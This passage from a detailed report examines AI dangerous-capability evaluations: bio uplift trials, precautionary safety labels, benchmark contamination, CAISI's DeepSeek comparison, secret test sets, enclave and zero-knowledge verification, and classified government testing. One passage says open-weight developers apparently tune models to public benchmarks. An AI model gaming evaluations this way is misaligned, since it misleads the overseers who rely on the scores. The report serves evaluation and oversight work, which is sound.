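where $\bar x_C$ and $\bar x_M$ are the average scores of the control group and the model group, and $s_C$ and $s_M$ are their standard errors. If the 13 points are a standard deviation and each group had nine people, both standard errors are 4.3 points and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.6. If the margin is already a 95% interval, the range is 1.4 to 4.4. If it is a standard error, the range is 0.8 to 7.5, and the trial measured next to nothing. The lower threshold of 2.8 falls inside all three ranges.

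No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score in the model group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that a model had passed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised tests for ruling capabilities out, so it may not have considered this a serious problem.

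The expert judgement was also mixed. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the trial, every participant made at least one critical mistake. The Deloitte sessions had no numerical threshold. The experts wrote a detailed report, which Anthropic summarises in a few sentences.

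Anthropic had made much of the decision before the trial. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing its previous top model that the next one would get stronger safeguards, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to practice running them. Anthropic explains that its policy also applies the higher safeguards to a model that it has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. An outsider who saw only the label "ASL-3" would therefore have learned very little about the trial. Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards and might remove them.

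Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results as sensitive, but shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. It says it does not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. The biology chapter does not describe this model. This omission matters more to readers than the missing rubric, because Anthropic uses the model to convert a score on a written plan into a level of risk.

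### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry without an uplift trial. Its evidence came from question sets and expert opinion.

The measured results were not alarming. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it outscored every previous model but stayed below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. On a test of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a procedure rather than reading about it, it scored between 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, and 80%, the score experts reached by consensus.

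OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model without safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. Outside testers at SecureBio thought the model's ability to find and combine sources would be useful to a malicious actor.

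These are opinions about uplift, since nobody attempted the same tasks without the model. They also fit OpenAI's High threshold badly, because it concerns novices and the experts were most impressed by what the model could do for people who weren't novices.

OpenAI justified the decision on the grounds that each recent model had been slightly better than the last, and earlier ones were already "on the cusp" of High. This argument is sensible, since a series of small steps can take a model over a threshold without any single test result showing when it happened, but it doesn't identify which step crossed the threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

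A month later, OpenAI put GPT-5 in the same class for a different reason. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the model performing about as well as o3, an older model that OpenAI had left below High. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on a new troubleshooting test, but o3 kept the best score on tacit knowledge, and SecureBio found the two broadly similar. OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". A reader who took the label as a measurement would therefore infer a jump in ability that OpenAI's tests did not show.

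The error bars in both system cards also need careful reading. OpenAI computes its 95% confidence intervals by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each question. If a model solved the same 30 questions out of 100 on every attempt, the interval would have zero width, even if those 100 questions were unrepresentative. A Wilson interval for the same result would run from about 22% to 40%. OpenAI acknowledges that its method can underestimate uncertainty on very small datasets.

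### CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

By 2026, Anthropic was using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers existing weapons. According to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers novel weapons and mainly concerns trained, well-funded actors.

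The contents list of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, as well as expert testing, several automated tests for CB-1 and one for CB-2. According to *Section 2*, another page of the same online summary, the model had probably crossed CB-1, and it saturated many of the tests, scoring too high for them to measure further progress. The page adds that Anthropic's new policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, which is most of what is left to rely on when tests saturate.

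In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July, Anthropic again placed Claude Opus 5 past CB-1 and short of CB-2. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as "limited", and added a note of uncertainty in brackets.

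"Much less clear" is a useful statement of analytic confidence, but without a likelihood, readers can't tell whether Anthropic put the chance of being wrong at 10% or 45%. It is also hard to see how a model can significantly help well-resourced attackers and still be below a threshold for helping them. Presumably the threshold depends on how much the model helps or whether the weapon is new, but readers would need to see the criteria and the results side by side to know.

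Anthropic also responded to doubt in opposite ways at the two thresholds. In 2025, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the novice threshold, so it treated the model as though it had. In 2026, it had serious doubts about whether Mythos 5 had passed CB-2 and left the model below that threshold. The newer policy may explain the change. "We treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" describes a precaution, while "does not cross CB-2" reports a finding, so the two statements deserve different weight.

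Uplift trials are harder to run for CB-2 because the participants would have to be trained scientists working for months, and few are available. The judgement therefore depends more on a small number of specialists. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had one expert spend two days testing whether Opus 4 could help with novel weapons.

### A public trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks ranged from basic pipetting to producing a harmless virus, and together they modelled the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants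 protocols or taught them the tasks.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as the primary endpoint in advance.

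Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed this. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the model group would have moved the ratio above 1.

The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the model group. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at such low rates is roughly a doubling of the success rate. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

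Other results favoured the models somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was post hoc, done because low completion rates had made the primary endpoint uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a preplanned one. The estimate also applies to a single task, and the benefit over a whole sequence of tasks could be larger or smaller.

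This trial's results are compatible with Anthropic's private result, though the two look very different. Opus 4 was among the models in both trials, but access to the models multiplied scores by 2.5 in Anthropic's and made no visible difference in this one. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 is just inside both of Hong and colleagues' intervals. The trials also measured different things, since Anthropic's graded written plans and this one counted people who could make the cells grow. Anthropic itself describes written trials as much weaker proxies for the real thing. The participants' chat records suggest that people can get good plans and still have poor laboratory results. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

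The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. It can neither refute nor confirm a private finding that Mythos Preview gives novices significant help. It tested models from a year earlier and could easily have missed a doubling even with those, and a probable benefit of 1.4 times with older models does not show how much larger the benefit has become. The trial is close to irrelevant for CB-2, because undergraduates are a poor stand-in for a funded team of scientists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, partly because the participants may not have got the best out of the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse.

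The trial counts against very large effects in mid-2025. Both intervals end at 2.62, a little below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. On this evidence, Opus 4 probably did not need its extra safeguards against novices like these, though more skilled or more patient users might have got more from it. The trial also weakens the inference OpenAI had to make from question-set results to what novices could do, because models that outscored experts on virology questions did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

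### Acting before there is proof

If Opus 4 may not have needed its safeguards, was Anthropic wrong to add them? A small expected-cost calculation suggests not. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is past the threshold, $H$ the expected yearly harm if it is and has no safeguards, $r$ the share of that harm that safeguards prevent, and $C$ their yearly cost, including the legitimate researchers they block. Without safeguards the expected cost is $pH$. With them it is $C + p(1-r)H$. Safeguards are worth having when

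$$p > \frac{C}{rH}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $H$ is $1 billion, $r$ is 80% and $C$ is $10 million. The break-even probability is 1.25%. At a probability of 20%, leaving the model unprotected costs an expected $200 million a year and protecting it costs $50 million. If safeguards instead cost $200 million a year because they blocked much useful medical research, the break-even probability would rise to 25%, and a developer who put the probability at 20% should leave them off.

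The calculation also shows why a precautionary label doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. With the cheap safeguards, a developer should make the same decision at 2% as at 90%, so the label stays the same even if the evidence gets stronger from one model to the next. A developer that has already applied its safeguards also has less reason to finish the trial that would resolve the uncertainty.

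Defenders reply that waiting for proof costs more. In the example, spending half a year on a better trial would have an expected cost of $100 million without safeguards and $25 million with them. Half a year is about right, or even optimistic. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and the primary result was still inconclusive. *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent on similar grounds and calls the precautionary approach essential.

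This is a convincing defence of acting early, but a developer can act early and still publish its estimate. Anthropic could have applied ASL-3 on the same day and published a rough probability without helping an attacker. OpenAI did part of this with GPT-5 when it gave organisational readiness as its main reason, which told readers that the test results were not the main reason for the decision.

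## Test sets kept secret

Uplift trials take months, so most of what developers and governments know about a new model comes from question sets and practical tasks they can run in a few days. Keeping the questions secret protects these tests from contamination, but hardly anyone else can then check the scores.

### How contamination raises a score

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can get some questions right by remembering the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without memorised answers, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. It gets that quarter right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 25% + 45% = 70%. A confidence interval does not account for this error. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 73% and exclude the true figure of 60%.

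A developer can search its training data for exact copies of test questions and delete them, but translations, paraphrases and forum discussions of the answers are much harder to find. A developer can also overfit to a test without training on anything like it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best on the well-known benchmarks.

Researchers can measure the effect by writing a new test that closely resembles the old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public set of school mathematics questions. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost very little. The effect varies so much between developers that readers can't correct for it by taking a standard amount off every score.

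Users of a public benchmark often find and report wrong answers in the key or bugs in the scoring program, but very few people can check a secret test for such errors. A test also becomes less secret with use, because a tester who sends questions to a model over the internet gives them to the company that runs the model.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that also tests models under agreements with American developers, ran its own evaluation and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's nine benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

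| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (imputed) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | non-public | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
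| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 79% | 63% | none | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI describes two of these tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning. This test set is "semi-private", meaning that a few third parties may have seen the tasks, so "uncontaminated" is slightly too strong for ARC-AGI-2.

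The software results suggest contamination but don't establish it. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and by 34 points on PortBench, which is secret. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the secret one. OpenAI may also have tuned its small model to the public test, or PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones. V4 Pro's largest deficit, 39 points, came on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists as public. The difference between two months and eight may therefore be due as much to which abilities DeepSeek chose to report as to leaked questions.

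### How CAISI turns scores into months

To combine the nine tests, CAISI borrowed a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the question is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. If two models attempt the same question, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points multiply the odds by 3. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so the ratio is

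$$3^{(1260-800)/200}=3^{2.3}\approx 12.5$$

In July, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a factor of 10, which would make the ratio about 14. The 3 is probably $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, rounded. Each ability score has a 95% margin of ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference is 460 ± 40 points, and the odds ratio is between 10 and 16.

The odds ratio of 12.5 looks larger than the gap between the scores in the table because it applies to a single question. If GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving a hard question, V4 Pro has a 7% chance. If GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance of solving an easy one, V4 Pro has an 89% chance. On a test with equal numbers of both, the average scores would be about 75% and 48%, and the odds computed from those averages differ by a factor of only about 3.

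This probably doesn't account for everything. The odds ratio computed from the average scores is about 5 on the cybersecurity test, 1.3 on FrontierScience and 1 on PUMaC. Using a single ability score assumes that GPT-5.5's advantage is the same in every field, but the advantage looks much larger in cybersecurity than in science. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues raise a broader doubt in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). The standard tools were made for human exams, while AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may be bunched together. CAISI fitted its statistical model to 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

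The size of the gap between the models also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine tests in the table, the cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-2 therefore count for a fifth each, PortBench for a tenth, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth. V4 Pro did worst on the tests that count most, so it is 20 points behind GPT-5.5 with CAISI's weights, compared with 14 on a plain average of the nine scores. Weighting the domains equally is sensible, because a developer could otherwise improve its position by adding a fourth mathematics test, but other sensible weightings would give a smaller gap.

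The cybersecurity score is the one most relevant to dangerous capabilities, and it has the weakest basis. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the test's 285 challenges and imputed the overall score, which means that it estimated the missing results. In principle, it can work out the model's ability from the challenges the model attempted, take the difficulty of the others from the results of other models, and average the predicted probabilities:

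$$\hat s=\frac{1}{285}\sum_{j=1}^{285}\sigma(\hat\theta-\hat\delta_j)$$

This works well if the subset is large and representative, but CAISI did not report its size. In July, CAISI gave error margins for V4 Pro's other scores but not for this one.

Sampling error explains little of the lag in months. If GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level, the American frontier gained some 460 points in the roughly eight months before GPT-5.5, or about 55 a month. At that rate, a margin of ±28 points corresponds to about half a month either way. The choice of tests and weights could easily move the estimate by more than that.

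### Whether anyone else can check the result

CAISI found American models ahead of Chinese ones on a test that it keeps secret. A sceptic could question this result because CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which restricts exports of AI chips to China and benefits from evidence that Chinese models are behind.

CAISI replies that it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. Both steps help, but only partly. Outsiders have only CAISI's word for the commitment, which it could have made checkable by publishing a hash of the list beforehand. Reproducing a score on multiple-choice questions shows that the model was working properly, but PortBench and the cybersecurity test also depend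 on the software that lets the model use tools, and a poor choice of software could hold one model back more than another.

The sceptic's point also applies to only part of the result. PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps secret, and it has a tenth of the total weight. Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the weighted gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 falls from 20 points to 13, and most of the remaining gap comes from the public cybersecurity test. Because V4 Pro's model weights are public, a Chinese university could write its own secret software test, run it on the same models, and publish a rival result.

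CAISI's later work gives another reason to trust the agency. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. An agency that was rigging its tests would be unlikely to rate a Chinese model so highly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached the same conclusion with its own test suite, although the two institutes work together closely and may share some blind spots.

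### Other estimates of the gap

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, a larger gap than its benchmarks suggested. DeepSeek's disagreement with CAISI is therefore smaller than the difference between the two months implied by those benchmarks and CAISI's estimate of eight. Fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), cite estimates of an American lead of about seven months and consider DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with them.

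The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and late May 2026. Like CAISI, Epoch AI uses item response theory, but according to its *Methodology* it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for each question. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous rule. If it instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

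The estimated lag also depends on which model's release one counts from. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5, which it had matched, or five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 uses the first method, and Epoch AI uses the second.

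Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It suspects their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. This supports CAISI's explanation of the difference, even if the GPT-5.4 mini results make V4 Pro a less clear example than it appears.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, in cybersecurity only. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. The 4-to-7-month range therefore somewhat understates V4 Pro's lag. But UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models'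 capabilities and says it has probably underestimated them slightly.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which was released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an unusually wide interval for the overall score because the score rests on one public benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks. The report gives GLM-5.2 24% on this benchmark. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The set-up had presumably changed, which can alter a score even when the questions are public.

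Later estimates of the gap are no smaller. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cyber index to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models. A Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that the general gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips.

Together, the estimates support a lag of roughly four to eight months for open-weight models in the first half of 2026. Defenders who want to fix their systems before attackers get an unrestricted model of the same strength should plan for about four months. The secret tests moved the estimate towards eight months, the more reassuring figure.

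### The Virology Capabilities Test

If CAISI published PortBench, the only loss would be its usefulness as a test. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is different because its questions are themselves hazardous. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced it in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (2025), a joint project of SecureBio and other groups. Its 322 questions, many of them with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories and concentrate on tacit knowledge. For each question, the model has to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

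Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model in the study, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. A complete answer key would work as a troubleshooting manual for growing viruses, so the test's developers restrict who can see it.

Outsiders can still verify a fair amount. They know the number of questions, the format, the scoring rule and how the experts took the test, so they can calculate, for example, that o3's score has a 95% interval of about 38% to 49% from sampling error alone. They can also compare scores from different organizations that have the questions. If SecureBio and a developer test the same model separately and get similar results, neither is likely to have made a serious scoring error.

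Outside readers cannot verify that the answer key is right. An expert average of 22.1% could mean that the questions are very hard, that the all-or-nothing scoring is harsh, or that the key reflects the habits of the people who wrote it. Virologists disagree about laboratory technique, and a model that had learned the most common opinions might match the key better than a specialist with good reasons for working differently. Other experts reviewed the questions, which makes errors in the key less likely. An independent panel of virologists could resolve much of the remaining doubt by reviewing a random sample under supervision and publishing how often they agreed with the key.

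It can even be unclear which test was used. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on 350 virology questions that also came from SecureBio, but the published set has 322, so scores on the two sets may not be comparable.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A developer that won't release its weights and a tester that won't release its questions have a problem. If the tester sends the questions, the developer can record them. If the developer sends the weights, the tester could copy a model worth billions of dollars. A secure enclave offers a way round this. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would run as follows:

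1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may output, such as a single score.
2. A server loads the program into the enclave, and the chip encrypts the enclave's memory.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. Only then does the developer send its weights and the tester its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
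5. The program runs the test, releases the score with an attestation, and deletes everything else.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has piloted this arrangement with Anthropic and UK AISI, using an openly available model and public questions instead of secret ones. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Their design also lets customers check later that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit, which guards against a developer submitting one model for testing and selling another.

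Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that most typical language-model queries ran less than 7% slower on Nvidia's H100 chip when its enclave features were switched on. The engineering is a bigger problem than the slowdown, because a frontier model runs on many chips at once and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

Enclaves also have to withstand attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for a test that never ran. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre has that access, so a neutral site would be safer.

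Another drawback is that the tester sees only the agreed output. Testers often learn from transcripts that a tool was broken or that the model misunderstood the task. If the enclave releases only a score, they cannot distinguish a failure caused by a bug from a lack of ability.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer first publishes a commitment $c$, a fingerprint of its weights $w$. It then translates the model's calculations into a large system of equations, runs the model on questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and produces a proof that it knows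 weights for which

$$\mathrm{Commit}(w)=c \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f_w(x_i)=y_i\right]=s$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's answer to question $i$, the bold 1 counts each correct answer once, and $s$ is the published score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and checking takes far less work than producing it.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a pass that normally takes seconds at most. If each question in the VCT fitted into one pass, proving a score on all 322 would take about 80 hours. For a model 100 times as large, it would take 11 months, assuming that proving time grows in proportion to model size and the work isn't split between machines. Agentic tests, in which a model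 may take hundreds of steps with outside tools, would be harder still.

The developer also has to see the questions, because it runs the model on them to produce the proof, and faster computers won't change that. South and colleagues use public questions. With some additions, their method could hide the questions from the public, but not from the developer. It would therefore suit a hazardous set like the VCT, which some developers already have. It would be of no use for PortBench, whose value depends on developers not having it, whereas an enclave can handle both sets.

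Neither method shows that the test was good. A developer could still use a poor prompt or prove only its most reassuring result, so outsiders would need to see the prompts and know how many times the developer ran the test.

Enclaves are closer to practical use because suitable chips are already on sale, but published work on both methods still consists of pilots and prototypes. For its July evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The companies behind those services could in principle record what CAISI sends, so PortBench stays secret only as long as they don't.

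## Government tests in classified settings

CAISI keeps PortBench secret so that developers can't train on it, but governments usually classify a test because an adversary would learn something from the questions, the answers or even the scores. The developer's own staff may then be unable to see how their model did, and the public gets a summary at most.

### Why some tests have to be secret

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design and the production of weapons material is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. A model trained only on public text could in principle work out a correct design detail, and the transcript would then be secret. Marking a model's answers can also reveal secrets. If an official marks nine of ten competing answers wrong, anyone who sees the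 marks learns which one is right.

No equivalent law covers hacking, but a realistic test can still reveal what a government knows or fears. A simulated copy of a military network would show the real network's weak points, and a threshold set just above the abilities of a hostile state's hackers would show how much the government knows about those hackers.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers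 "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning its score.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. They build on August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

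CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", but the announcement does not give the number of evaluations that were classified. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

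Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which began in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had more than ten member agencies. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CAISI could hardly employ specialists in all of these fields on its budget of $10 million a year, so it borrows them from other agencies.

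### How much CAISI publishes

Very few of the 40 evaluations are public. NIST's news list for CAISI includes two joint tests with UK AISI from 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and two evaluations of DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, brings the total to five. If the 40 include evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI had published at most one in eight. If they include only tests under agreements with developers, as the wording of the announcement suggests, it had published at most one in 20.

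Since 2024, CAISI's published evaluations have focused on Chinese models, with American models as comparisons. This is partly because the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST notes that some of the private benchmarks in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation came from CAISI's work with other federal agencies, so government expertise can shape a public result even when the test questions are secret.

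The July 2026 joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is a good example of how these results are reported. It gives the number of attempts, the compute limit, 95% intervals for the main scores and a list of ways the test was easier than a real attack. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in 6 and 7. With so few attempts, the Wilson intervals are wide, running from 2% to 40% for Kimi K3 and from 40% to 89% for the best model.

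The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 "is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The single success supports this claim, at least for similar simulations. The institutes warn readers about the quality of the evidence by calling the evaluation preliminary, but they don't say how likely the model is to succeed against real companies or state their level of analytic confidence.

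CAISI has published less since then. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented Trump's order. Senator Ted Budd (2026) then asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July. By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it had stopped publishing its research.

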